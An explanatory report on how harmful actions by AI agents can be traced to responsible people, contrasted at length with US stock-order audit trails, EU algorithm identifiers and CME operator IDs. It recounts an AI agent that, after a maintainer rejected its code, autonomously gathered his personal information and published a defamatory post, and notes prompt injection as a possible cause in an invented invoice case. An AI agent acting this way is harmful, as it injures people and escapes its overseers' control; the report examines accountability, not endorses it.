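# Tracing harmful actions by AI agents to the responsible person

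## Why an AI agent's action can be hard to trace to a person

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that acts through software tools, often over many steps and without a human approving each one. Besides writing replies as a chatbot does, it can send an email, run a command or pay a bill. Each such request to outside software is a tool call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call as anything the model triggers that makes an outside system read, write, compute or send information, which includes harmless look-ups as well as payments.

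The number of such tools has grown fast. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the number of MCP servers that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later.

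When an AI agent's tool call does harm, tracing it means establishing which person it leads back to. Every agent has a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, and a deployer, the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it. A hobbyist running an agent on a home computer is both, but in a company the two often differ. Stock market orders that pass through many intermediaries are similarly hard to trace, and US rules now tie each order to the customer or trader it came from, but no system that broad covers AI agents.

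### A forged invoice

In an invented case, Dana works in a company's accounts department and asks the company's agent to chase unpaid bills. The agent looks up the overdue accounts and hands the reminders to a sub-agent, a second agent that it starts for this one job. The sub-agent writes to customers using an outside company's email tool. One customer receives an invoice for work Dana's company never did, with bank details that are not the company's. The customer pays, and complains a month later.

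Dana and, through her, her employer are the agent's principals. The employer is also the deployer. Two other businesses are involved, and each party holds a different part of the record.

| Party | Part in the case | Records it would normally hold | What those records leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Principal | Her request and the agent's reply | What the agent passed to the sub-agent; the email, unless it left from her own mailbox |
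| Her employer | Deployer, and principal through Dana | Whatever its agent software logs | Events inside the other companies' systems |
| Model provider | Runs the language model behind both agents | Prompts and outputs, filed under the employer's account | Dana's name, unless the employer passes it on; whether the email went out |
| Email service | Runs the email tool | Time, key, sender address, recipient, message | Whether an agent or a person made the call; who wanted it made |
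| Customer | Victim | The email and the forged invoice | Everything behind the sender address |

The customer's copy of the email is consistent with several explanations. Dana may have asked for a forgery. A stranger may have planted instructions in a message that the sub-agent read (prompt injection). The model may have made up the invoice from bad data. Or a thief may have copied the key to the email tool, in which case no agent was involved.

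### Credential, person and responsibility

An investigator must establish which credential the agent used, which person that credential traces to, and whether that person is responsible for the action. People confuse these questions and can mistake a good answer to one for an answer to the others.

A credential is the password, key or token that software uses to show a service that it is allowed to act. The email service checks the credential at every call, so it is usually easy to find out which one was used. In Dana's case, the service's log would show a key issued to her employer for the billing system. That identifies a company and a piece of software, but not a person.

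Tracing the key to Dana requires a record that links the email, the sub-agent's run, the main agent's session and the request she typed. Surapani and colleagues argue that a security system should check "whose authority is exercised, for what task, through which delegation chain". Their model has five layers, which from top to bottom are the human user, the deployer, the main agent, the sub-agents and the tool. Authority should only flow downwards, and every action at the bottom should be traceable to a human who allowed it.

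Checking only the credential can miss what computer security has long called the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary with wide powers uses them for someone who lacks them. Suppose Dana may send reminders but not issue invoices, while the billing system's key permits both. If Dana asks the system to issue an invoice, the email service accepts the valid key and sends the message. Its log then records a permitted action, although nobody with permission to issue invoices requested it.

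Responsibility is a further judgement about who must answer for the action in law or under a policy. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) say that a responsible party's decisions must have made the harm more likely, and that the party must have been able to foresee it, judged by what a reasonably informed person in that role would have expected. Unless a thief sent the email, Dana's request meets the first condition, since no sub-agent would have run without it. It is far less clear whether anyone could have foreseen that a request to chase unpaid bills would lead to a forged invoice. Even if the action is traced perfectly to Dana, her employer or a software supplier might therefore have to answer for the loss.

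Companies usually do not blame the person who typed the request. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, that asked IT and security professionals who is responsible for an agent's unintended action. Only 6% named the user who started the action. The most common answer was security or IT teams (28%), followed by development or engineering (25%), and 15% did not know. Aembit, a vendor of access software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write its questions.

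### Where the trail breaks

In ordinary deployments, the link between credential and person is often missing from the start because the agent has no identity of its own. Baron's survey asked how an agent appears when it acts, and respondents could give several answers. Shared or generic service accounts, which belong to software rather than a person, were the answer of 43% of respondents, while 31% said that agents operate under a human user's identity and 36% said that they assign agents a dedicated identity.

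Shared accounts and keys make actions harder to trace because everyone using them looks the same in the logs. If Dana's agent, a payroll script and a colleague's agent all use one key for the email service, the service's log records all three under one name. The employer can still work out who sent what if its own software recorded which of them used the key and when. Otherwise, nobody can recover that information from the email service later. Keys that are rarely changed make the problem worse, because a former employee or a thief can use a copy for as long as the key stays valid. A third of the respondents did not know how often their agents' credentials change, and 9% said rarely or never.

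An agent that works under a person's own login leaves the opposite sort of record, one that wrongly names that person as the actor. Smith (2026), in *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials*, describes an engineer using an agent for design work on a company laptop. The agent needed details of the firm's Amazon cloud systems and used the engineer's existing login to look them up. The story comes from HYPR, a vendor with a product for this problem, but the situation is ordinary. A log that records only the login would show the engineer looking up those details. If Dana's sub-agent had sent the invoice from her mailbox, the log would likewise show Dana sending it, and she would have to prove that she had not.

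Giving each agent its own identity fixes both faults but doesn't identify the person behind an action. An investigator can see that the billing sub-agent sent the email, but forty people in the accounts department may be able to start that sub-agent. The record must therefore also include the name of the person who did.

The records of an agent's action are also split between companies. Dana's employer numbers its agent sessions, the model provider numbers its requests and the email service numbers its messages. Unless someone designed these numbers to match, the investigator has to line up the three logs by timestamp, which works when there is little activity but fails when the agent has started dozens of sub-agents in the same minute. The employer can also read only its own log and must ask the other two companies for theirs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents,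 Human Consequences* (2025) summarises a closed workshop in Washington where participants spoke of a coming "traceability crisis", because current logging is designed on the assumption that an identifiable human is behind each action, while agents work across tools and organisations in ways that can hide the human or the company. Some participants thought that investigators would eventually have to settle for attribution by probability.

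### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Dana's employer at least knows that it runs an agent, but in February 2026 an agent did harm in public and nobody could say whose agent it was.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. An account called crabby-rathbun on the code-sharing site GitHub proposed a small change to make the library faster. Willison (2026) noted at the time that the proposal was clearly machine-written and that the account's profile carried the crustacean emoji typical of OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. Shambaugh turned the change down because the project wants every contribution to have a human behind it who understands the code. The agent, under the name MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused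 Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. It had searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact.

The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) gave Shambaugh's side on 12 February, the day after the post appeared. By then the credential, a GitHub account, was public knowledge, but the person responsible had not been identified. Shambaugh pointed out that no central company runs such agents or can switch them off, since OpenClaw is installed on hundreds of thousands of personal computers and works with models from many sources.

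Using a method from a reader, Robert Lehmann, Shambaugh charted the account's public GitHub activity and found that it had worked for 59 hours without a break, from a Tuesday evening to the Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. In his follow-up on The Shamblog, he took this as good evidence that software was acting on its own. The chart could not show who had started the software or with what instructions. The agent's own account was contradictory, since in one comment it mentioned guidance from its operator and also said that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh asked anyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. To prove ownership, they were to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would show that the sender controlled the account, but it would not establish the sender's name.

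The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a statement that Shambaugh published on The Shamblog, the operator said that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and that they switched between models from several providers so that "no one company had the full picture". The operator called the project a social experiment, denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand, and said they routinely sent the agent messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes an apology to Shambaugh. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and background but did not share them.

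Even with the operator's statement, Shambaugh could only estimate the odds of what had happened. He gave a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human posing as an agent wrote it. The messages between the operator and the agent could show which was true, but Shambaugh had no activity logs beyond GitHub's, and he noted that the operator's statement might be made up.

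A victim with only public data could not trace the agent, but Shambaugh's word for it, "untraceable", is slightly too strong. GitHub and the model providers would ordinarily hold sign-up details, network addresses or payment records. A court order to those companies might have identified the operator, but this was never tested. The separate accounts and the rotation of models would have slowed such a search. The operator said the separate accounts were meant to keep personal data from leaking, which is an ordinary precaution, but they also hide the owner.

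### How many organisations can trace their agents

Most figures on traceability come from surveys that vendors paid for. The most relevant is *Securing Autonomous AI Agents*, which the Cloud Security Alliance ran online in September and October 2025 and released in February 2026. It received 285 responses from IT and security professionals (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Strata Identity, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and co-wrote the questions.

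In that survey, 28% said they could reliably trace agent actions in all their environments, 46% could do so only in some, 9% could not do it at all and 16% were unsure. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes the 28% as able to trace an action "to a human or system", while Strata's own account of the results refers to tracing back to "a human sponsor". A trail that ends at a service account would meet only the first description, so the share of organisations that can trace an action to a person may well be below 28%. Strata also reports that 44% of organisations authenticate agents with static keys, but in the press release the 44% includes organisations that only plan to use them.

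*Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that 40% of the organisations surveyed had agents in production and another 31% were running pilots or tests, so many had little practice to describe. Only 21% kept a real-time list of their agents, and without one an investigator may not know which agent's log to open.

In Baron's January 2026 survey, which had 228 responses, 69% agreed that they can trace an agent's actions back to "the underlying context or initiator". But only 25% agreed strongly, which is close to Strata's 28%, and "context" is even less specific than "system". In March, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reported that 68% of the same respondents cannot clearly tell agent activity from human activity. The full report shows that 32% can tell them apart "very clearly"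 and that the 68% is everyone else, which may include people who can tell them apart fairly well.

The two surveys suggest that about a quarter of organisations are confident they can trace their agents' actions, and that most of the others can do so some of the time. These are the opinions of people who answered an online questionnaire. Neither survey tested whether respondents could identify who was behind a particular email. Both sponsors also sell products or services to improve tracing, which gives them a commercial interest in poor results.

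*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents, using public information and correspondence with the developers, according to MIT's *The AI Agent Index*. Particle.news' summary, *MIT Index Finds AI Agents Proliferating With High Autonomy and Thin Safety*, reports that 21 of the 30 do not disclose that they are automated, and many imitate a person using the Chrome browser from a home connection. Only seven publish a fixed range of network addresses or a stable user-agent string, the text that identifies a program to a website. A website operator who mistakes an agent for a human visitor has no reason to ask whose agent it is. Even an accurate user-agent string names only the product and does not identify the customer using it.

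The Index is less informative about records inside companies. In a passage quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2026), it states that for many of the agents sold to businesses, public sources leave it unclear whether anyone can monitor an individual run. Some of those products may log every run without advertising it. A customer like the one who paid Dana's forged invoice would have no way to find out whether such logs existed before the dispute began.

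## How the US order trail links every trade to a customer

Before the 2020s, an investigator studying a suspicious trade on the US stock market had much the same trouble as the customer who paid Dana's forged invoice. The records were spread across several companies, each with its own numbering. US exchanges have since built the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database that covers every order in listed shares and options. It links the events recorded by all the brokers and exchanges that handled an order, so investigators can follow the order back to its originator, the customer or trader who first placed it.

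### Blue sheets and the other early trails

For decades, regulators who wanted to know who had bought a share sent brokers paper questionnaires, called blue sheets because the forms were blue. Trading grew so fast in the late 1980s that regulators replaced the paper with electronic requests and replies, according to the *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Regulators still use the electronic blue sheets. A broker's reply gives the security, date, price, amount and account number. For a customer's trade, it also gives the customer's name, address, taxpayer number and employer.

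Blue sheets therefore identify people well, but they cover only completed trades. They miss most of the evidence of spoofing, for example, in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them, to give other traders a false picture of demand. In 2012 blue sheets also generally lacked the time of the trade. The SEC had only just begun to require it for large traders, defined as those trading at least two million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or ten times as much in a month.

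Two other systems did record orders. The Order Audit Trail System (OATS) began with a 1996 settlement between the SEC and the brokers' association that is now the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for brokers. OATS first covered shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange and later all listed shares. A similar settlement in 2000 required a group of options exchanges to build the Consolidated Options Audit Trail System (COATS).

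Combining these sources was slow and produced errors. An analyst can match records from two systems only if the records share a field, such as an order number, and often they did not. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the notice that announced the new system, called it impractical to follow an order once brokers had passed it on, split it or merged it with others across several markets. The older trails also did not identify the customer, so a regulator looking at two streams of orders could not tell whether the same person was behind both.

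On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the flash crash. Staff at the SEC and the futures regulator took almost five months to publish their reconstruction of it. The SEC proposed a single order trail on 26 May 2010 and adopted it in July 2012 as Rule 613.

### What Rule 613 requires

Rule 613 ordered the exchanges and FINRA to write a joint plan for a database, submit the plan to the SEC and make their members comply with it. The SEC approved the plan in 2016, brokers joined in phases from 2020, and the exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024, twelve years after the rule. Today 26 exchanges and FINRA jointly own the CAT, and a FINRA subsidiary called FINRA CAT runs it. The rule remains in force, although the SEC proposed in November 2026 to rescind it, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding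 Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

The rule covers an order from the moment a broker receives or creates it until it trades or someone cancels it. At each step, the firm handling the order must report the customer, the order, the firms that sent and received it, the date and time, and the terms. If the order moves between desks inside one firm, the firm must identify the desk that receives it. If someone changes the order, the firm must report the new price and the remaining size. When the order trades, the firm must report the price and size and whether it was acting for a customer or for itself.

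The SEC dropped some of its first ideas after reading 64 comment letters. It had wanted reports in real time but settled for 8 a.m. on the next trading day. It had also wanted every order to carry one identifying number from start to finish, which would have required each firm that handled an order to pass on another firm's number unchanged. The final rule requires only that the central database can link an order's events afterwards, so every firm can keep its own numbering. The joint plan calls this method a "daisy chain".

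### One order from customer to trade

Suppose Elena uses Broker A's app to order 1,000 shares. Broker A passes the order to Broker B, which splits it in two. Broker B sends one piece to an exchange and the other to an alternative trading system, a private trading venue run by another broker. The numbers in the table are made up, but the event names come from the CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026), the manual that the exchanges issue to brokers.

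| Step | Who reports which event | Main contents | Identifiers that join the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena places the order | Broker A: New Order | Account code, share, buy or sell, quantity, price, special instructions, time | Order A-17 |
| A sends it to Broker B | Broker A: Order Route | Sender, destination, terms, time | Order A-17, hand-off R-5 |
| B receives it | Broker B: Order Accepted | Sender, receiver, terms, time | Hand-off R-5, order B-90 |
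| B splits it | Broker B: Child Order, twice | Quantity and terms of each piece, time | Order B-90, pieces B-91 and B-92 |
| B sends out the pieces | Broker B: Order Route, twice. The exchange and the private venue each report receipt | Sender, destination, terms, time | Piece B-91, hand-off R-8, exchange order X-3; piece B-92, hand-off R-9, venue order V-6 |
| The pieces trade | The exchange and the private venue each report a trade | Price, quantity, time, and whether the firm acted for a customer or for itself | Orders X-3 and V-6 |
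| The shares reach Elena's account | The broker that books them: Post-Trade Allocation | Account code, quantity, price, time | Account code |

An investigator who starts from the trade on the exchange can follow the numbers backwards. The exchange received order X-3 as hand-off R-8, which Broker B sent for piece B-91. That piece was part of order B-90, which Broker B received as hand-off R-5 from Broker A's order A-17. Broker A entered A-17 under Elena's account code. Only the database needs to contain the whole sequence. Broker A and the exchange never see each other's order numbers.

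The CAT's software links these events automatically, then gives them all one shared number, the CAT-Order-ID. The linking has to be automatic because the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. If Elena had changed or cancelled her order, an Order Modified or Order Cancelled event would have joined the chain under the same order number.

The last step matters more when an investment manager buys for many clients in one order. The manager's order shows who decided to buy, while the allocation shows whose account received the shares.

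Some links in the chain are still missing. Brokers often combine several customers' orders into one larger order of their own, which the CAT's rules call a representative order. Tracing a trade to a customer then requires a link from the larger order back to each customer's order. Some firms can't report this link because the software that holds customers' orders isn't directly connected to the software that trades. The SEC has excused such cases until January 2028. In December 2024 the system also stopped linking the quotes of options market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell. Until July 2030, brokers don't have to report what they call out on an exchange's trading floor.

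### Clocks and deadlines

Electronic events carry timestamps in milliseconds. FINRA's *Consolidated Audit Trail*, a chapter of its 2026 guidance to brokers, gives the maximum drift for a firm's clock as 50 milliseconds. If brokers rely on an outside company to keep their clocks accurate, FINRA recommends that they collect the company's logs and check them every day.

Even clocks within that limit can record events in the wrong order. Suppose Broker A's clock runs 50 milliseconds fast and Broker B's runs 50 milliseconds slow. Broker A sends Elena's order at 10:00:00.100 and stamps it 10:00:00.150. Broker B receives it 30 milliseconds later and stamps it 10:00:00.080, so the records show the order arriving before it was sent. Trading software can send and cancel many orders in that gap. Matching reports by timestamp alone would therefore often pair the wrong ones, and an investigator lining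 up the logs of Dana's sub-agents would have the same problem. The hand-off number R-5 makes the match certain, and the timestamps then help show what else was happening in the market.

All the reports in Elena's case are due at the same time. Deadlines count from the trading day, which traders write as T, and are in US Eastern Time.

| Deadline | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| T+1, 8 a.m. | Brokers and exchanges have sent in their reports |
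| T+1, noon | FINRA CAT has made its initial checks and sent back the errors |
| T+2, 8 a.m. | Regulators can use the raw data |
| T+3, 8 a.m. | Brokers and exchanges have sent corrections |
| T+6, 8 a.m. | Regulators can use the corrected and linked data |

For brokers, a trading day runs from 4:15 p.m. to 4:15 p.m., so an order placed at 4:30 p.m. goes in the next day's reports.

FINRA CAT used to add provisional links every day, on the evening of T+1. In March 2026, the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) ended this daily service, and provisional links are now added only when the SEC asks for them. Regulators now normally wait until T+6 for a complete, corrected chain, which is soon enough to investigate a manipulation but far too late to stop it.

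### How two codes stand for the customer

The trail in Elena's case ends at an account code. Each broker assigns every trading account a code, the Firm Designated ID (FDID), and uses it in all its reports. The code must be unique within the firm and stay the same over time. For a customer's account, the code cannot be the real account number, so a thief who stole the trading data could not use it to access the account.

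An FDID is specific to one firm. If Elena also has an account with Broker D, that broker will use a different code for her, and nothing in the two codes shows that they belong to the same person. A manipulator could exploit this by placing spoof orders through one broker and profiting from them through another.

The CAT Customer ID (CCID) closes that gap. It is a pseudonymous identifier, a code that stands for one person but reveals the name only to someone who holds the key or a lookup table. The CAT was originally going to collect taxpayer numbers, but brokers and security specialists objected to storing them there. In 2020 the SEC let the exchanges use a two-stage method that keeps the numbers out of the CAT, and a January 2026 order wrote that method into the plan. The January order, the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), has the same title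 as the March one and describes the process as follows.

Broker A takes Elena's taxpayer number and runs it through a set transformation. The result is the transformed identifier, or TID. FINRA describes it as "hashed", which means that the calculation is easy to do and hard to reverse. The broker sends the TID to an isolated part of the CAT, the CCID Subsystem, separately from everything else that it reports about Elena. The subsystem transforms the TID a second time, and the result is her CCID. If n is the taxpayer number, f the broker's transformation and g the subsystem's, then:

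CCID = g(f(n))

Every broker applies the same f, and there is only one g, so Elena's number leads to the same CCID whether it starts at Broker A or Broker D, and the two brokers don't have to communicate. A separate table, the Reference Database, connects that CCID to her FDID at each firm. A regulator can then pull up all her orders across brokers and exchanges.

No single party sees every stage. The brokers know Elena's taxpayer number and TID but never learn the CCID. The subsystem holds the TID and the CCID but not the taxpayer number, and regulators work with the CCID.

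Isolating the subsystem matters because hashing is weak protection for a short number. A US social security number has nine digits, so there are at most a billion of them. If f is an ordinary hash, anyone who stole a list of TIDs and knew f could run every possible number through it on a normal computer and look for matches. The second transformation protects the far more widely used CCIDs from this attack, as long as g stays secret.

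The method also depends on each person having exactly one CCID. Americans normally do, but a foreign customer who shows a passport to one broker and a national identity card to another would get two. The SEC accepts that this can make it harder to see all of that person's trading.

### From the code to a name

The CAT also used to collect customers' names, addresses and birth years. The SEC's January 2026 order ended the last of those requirements and provided for deleting the details already stored, so a regulator who finds a suspicious CCID must ask a broker who the person is.

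Suppose an analyst at the SEC sees that the customer behind one CCID placed thousands of orders at two brokers and cancelled nearly all of them. The Reference Database shows the FDIDs that belong to that CCID and the brokers that reported them. The analyst writes to each broker, quotes the FDID it reported and asks for the customer's name and address. The broker looks up the account in its own files and replies.

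The request has to quote the FDID because it is the only identifier that both the regulator and the broker recognise. The broker has never seen the CCID. The electronic blue sheet format has no field for either code, so regulators currently make these requests by hand, often by email.

Brokers' associations want a quicker way for regulators to get customer details. The Financial Information Forum, whose members include brokers and their technology suppliers, has proposed that FINRA run a system where regulators would submit FDIDs and receive the details. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents large brokers and banks, wants encrypted requests and replies to go through the CAT itself. The SEC supports the general idea and thinks such a system might eventually let it retire the blue sheets.

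The reply may contain more than one name, because under the plan the customers are the account holder and anyone else whose trading instructions the broker may accept. If Elena's brother is authorized to trade in her account, the trail leads to both of them, and the broker's phone recordings or login records may show which one placed the order. If a thief had taken over the account, the trail would still lead to Elena.

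### How broken links come to light

The database processes every submission in stages. It checks whether the file has arrived, whether it is readable and complete, and whether each record has valid entries in the right fields. Then, for each report that should have a matching report, it looks for the match, a stage the CAT NMS Plan calls linkage discovery.

If Broker B forgets to report that it accepted Elena's order, Broker A's Order Route event, with hand-off R-5, has no matching event to link to, so Broker A gets an error notice. Broker B gets one too, even though it sent nothing, because Broker A's report named it as the recipient. The same thing happens if an exchange's record, or the public report of an off-exchange trade, names a broker that has not filed the matching event.

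To repair the link, Broker B sends the missing event or corrects the faulty number by 8 a.m. on T+3. Firms can also send corrections for mistakes they find that the checks missed. FINRA's list of common failings includes missing the T+3 deadline and leaving wrong data uncorrected because no error notice arrived.

These checks work much better in the middle of the chain than at its start. Brokers A and B both report the hand-off, so a mistake by either shows up as a mismatch. Elena reports nothing, so if Broker A files her order under another customer's FDID, every later event still links and the chain leads to the wrong person. FINRA's remedy is for firms to compare samples of their CAT reports with their own order and trade records, drawing on all desks and order types.

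An error rate based only on failed checks would miss mistakes of this kind. FINRA advises brokers to look at the CAT's feedback every day, whatever their error rate. In April 2026 the SEC was still asking whether the CAT should have to meet a specified error rate, and how to calculate it.

Late corrections also cause problems because an event reported after its deadline can change links the system has already made. To save money, the exchanges suggested telling firms about linkage errors only twice, on the mornings of T+2 and T+3. A firm that sent a correction after that would not be told whether it had worked. Industry representatives objected that firms would have too little time and that the data would become less accurate.

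### Why the reports arrive and match

Everyone in the chain can be required to report to the CAT because there are few ways to join the chain. A broker can trade on a US exchange only if it is a member of one or works through a firm that is, and Rule 613 binds every member of an exchange or of FINRA. Each broker is therefore a gatekeeper, meaning a business whose cooperation is necessary for an action. It has also already collected the customer's identity and taxpayer number to open the account. By contrast, the person who ran the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh didn't have to be a member of any organization to do so.

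The trail stops when a US broker sends an order abroad, or to a firm that does not report to the CAT, because the recipient files no partner report. Orders from abroad have a similar problem. If a foreign broker trades through an account in its own name at a US firm, the trail leads only to that broker. To find out which client wanted the trade, a US regulator has to ask the broker or the regulator in the broker's country.

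Two brokers in the group can link their reports only if they mean the same thing by a hand-off number and know exactly when to report one. The CAT NMS Plan's manual for brokers is more than 400 pages long, and a companion volume, *CAT Industry Member Reporting Scenarios* (2025), works through examples. FINRA CAT still accepts data in a range of formats and has to convert it, which SEC staff say makes the results harder to process and interpret. The SEC has asked whether brokers should instead report in the FIX format, a standard they already use to send each other orders.

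Brokers most want to trim the requirement that both sides of a hand-off report it. A trade group for firms that trade with their own money has urged the SEC to stop collecting duplicate reports of orders and cancellations sent to exchanges, since the exchange reports them anyway. There is already an exception for instructions that brokers set for a whole connection instead of writing them into each order, such as not to pass an order on to other exchanges. Since January 2026, only the firm that receives the order has had to report such a setting. The SEC judged that the cost of having both sides report it outweighed the benefit, since senders often had no record of the setting. As a result, nobody independently confirms the receiver's report. Extending the exception to whole orders would save far more work, but it would make a missing or false report from an exchange much harder to notice.

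Finally, firms report because they face punishment if they don't. The exchanges and FINRA must enforce the rule against their own members, and they can fine, suspend or expel them. Expulsion would end most brokers' business. FINRA's examiners look for missing and inaccurate reports, and for firms that lack a proper procedure for checking their reports. Many brokers pay another company to report for them, but they remain responsible for the reporting. FINRA has found that some brokers failed to supervise the company they had hired.

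## How trading rules name the person behind an algorithm

The CAT traces a trade to the customer whose account it came from, but often no person typed the order. Professional trading without computer algorithms is now the exception, according to the European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a guide for national regulators. Each market has therefore had to decide what to record when a program places an order. European and Indian rules require a code for the program, while the Chicago futures exchanges ask who is monitoring it. Hong Kong attaches a client number to every order, and US share-trading rules make brokers control the orders they send to an exchange.

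### Europe's fields for decision and execution

The EU's main law on trading, MiFID II, took effect in January 2018 with two standards on identification. RTS 24 lists what exchanges and other trading venues must record about every order, and RTS 22 lists what investment firms must report to regulators about every completed transaction. The UK's regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), issued a 2019 instrument adapting both for use after Brexit.

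Both standards separate the investment decision (what to buy or sell) from the execution (how and where to do it). The RTS 24 article *Identification of the relevant parties* requires a venue to record the client, the member that submitted the order, the person or algorithm inside that firm responsible for the investment decision, and the person or algorithm responsible for the execution.

Suppose Marta has given Firm K, an investment firm and exchange member, a mandate to invest her savings as it sees fit. One of the firm's programs, REBAL-7, decides to buy 2,000 shares in a carmaker for her. Another, SLICE-3, splits the order into pieces and decides when to send each one. Nobody at Firm K looks at the order before it goes out. The main entries would be as follows, with invented codes.

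| Field | Entry | What the entry identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Member that submitted the order | Firm K's legal entity identifier, a 20-character company code | A firm |
| Client | Marta's national identification number | A person |
| Investment decision within firm | REBAL-7 | A program |
| Execution within firm | SLICE-3 | A program |

If a portfolio manager at Firm K had chosen the shares, that manager's identification number would replace REBAL-7. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), the text of RTS 22, explains that the execution field is there because whoever picks the venue or the timing can also manipulate the market.

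Each of these two fields holds one entry, even if several people or programs were involved in the order. FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision* tells a firm to determine which person took primary responsibility when more than one was involved. A trader who approved an algorithm's plan may therefore be missing from the report. ESMA considers a firm to be engaged in algorithmic trading if an algorithm set the price, size or timing of an order, even when a trader must authorise each order.

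A regulator who finds REBAL-7 in a report still has to ask Firm K who approved the program and who was on duty. The firm should know, because the rules require it to timestamp, approve and record every material change to its algorithms. High-frequency traders must keep more detailed order records, and the FCA's *Content and format of order records as referred to in Article 28* lists the full name of any person acting on the client's behalf among the contents of those records.

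The codes are only useful if firms agree on what counts as one algorithm or strategy, and they don't. ESMA warns that some firms might treat trading in many instruments and venues as a single strategy while others claim to have thousands, which makes abusive trading hard to link to a strategy. It now defines a strategy as decision logic that independently pursues a set trading objective and produces observable trading behaviour. ESMA also suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component or replace an outside supplier, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a different program that nobody has tested. An AI agent could change in the same way if its model provider updated the model while the agent kept its old identification code.

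When one firm passes an order to another, it can leave the reporting to the recipient only if it hands over the required information. Under the FCA's 2019 instrument, this includes the sending firm's code and the identity of the person or algorithm that made the investment decision at that firm. The recipient therefore gets these details with the order, whereas the CAT links the firms' reports afterwards.

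The biggest gap for AI agents is that a firm names a decision-maker only when it made the decision itself, either with its own money or under a mandate like Marta's. If Marta instead chooses the shares herself and Firm K only carries out her order, the investment decision field stays empty. It also stays empty if her own AI agent chooses them, so the report looks the same as if she had typed the order. RTS 22 has been under review, and ESMA (2025) published a report on it in June.

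### The person on duty at the Chicago exchanges

CME Group runs the largest US futures exchanges, including the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Every message sent to its trading platform, Globex, must carry an operator ID, except administrative messages such as logons. Many traders call the ID Tag 50, after its place in the message format. CME Group's *CME Globex Operator ID Requirements* (2020) requires the ID to represent a person or a team of people, even if a program generates all the orders.

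For an automated trading system, the person named is the one who is solely responsible for running it and "actively monitors at all times". The job typically includes switching strategies on and off, adjusting their settings and watching the live trading. People who run a system together can share a team ID, but each team needs a head trader. A firm can't put all its operators under one ID if they look after different systems.

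The ID also has to change with the shift. Suppose Ravi starts a trading program in Chicago in the morning and Lucy takes over from London at night. Orders from the same program must carry the ID of whichever of them is on shift. The firm can't avoid this by listing the executive who is financially responsible for the program as head trader on every shift. If the program breaks down and someone on a team has to enter an order by hand, that person must use an individual ID. A separate marker shows whether each order was manual or automated.

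Other traders can't see these IDs. Clearing members, the firms that stand behind trades at the exchange, must keep the IDs unique. They must also keep records, for at least five years, of who held each ID, and they normally have to identify the holder as soon as CME asks. A clearing member that carries a pooled account without knowing the traders in it must be able to get a trader's identity or make the account holder provide it.

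An operator ID identifies the person who was supposed to be watching, but not necessarily the program that sent the order. CME lets one person run any number of automated systems under the same ID, provided that the person can monitor them effectively. The ID also doesn't show who wrote the program or chose its strategy. European reports, by contrast, identify the program but not the person on duty.

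CME's rule would be hard to apply to AI agents that people leave alone for long periods. If someone's ID is on a system's orders for more than a normal working shift, they must show, when asked, that they have an effective way to monitor the system the whole time. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh barely supervised it, and probably could not have shown this.

### The US broker's duty to check every order

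Before 2011, some US brokers let fast-trading customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. The SEC banned this practice, known as naked access, by adopting the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010. Any broker with direct access to an exchange must now check orders automatically before they reach it, whether they come from its own traders, a customer or a customer's software.

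The checks must block orders that would take a customer past a preset credit limit or the broker past a preset capital limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat an earlier order. The broker has to restrict its trading systems to people it has authorised and make sure its surveillance staff see trades immediately. With narrow exceptions, it can't leave control of the checks to the customer or anyone else. The broker's chief executive must certify once a year that the controls comply with the rule.

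The rule doesn't add an identifier to orders or require the broker to find out which program the customer used. Investigators get the customer's identity through the CAT. The rule's benefit is that it makes the broker responsible for stopping a bad order before it trades. Futures brokers have a similar duty. The US futures regulator, the CFTC, adopted rules in 2012 requiring them to screen orders automatically against risk limits, according to its later proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading*.

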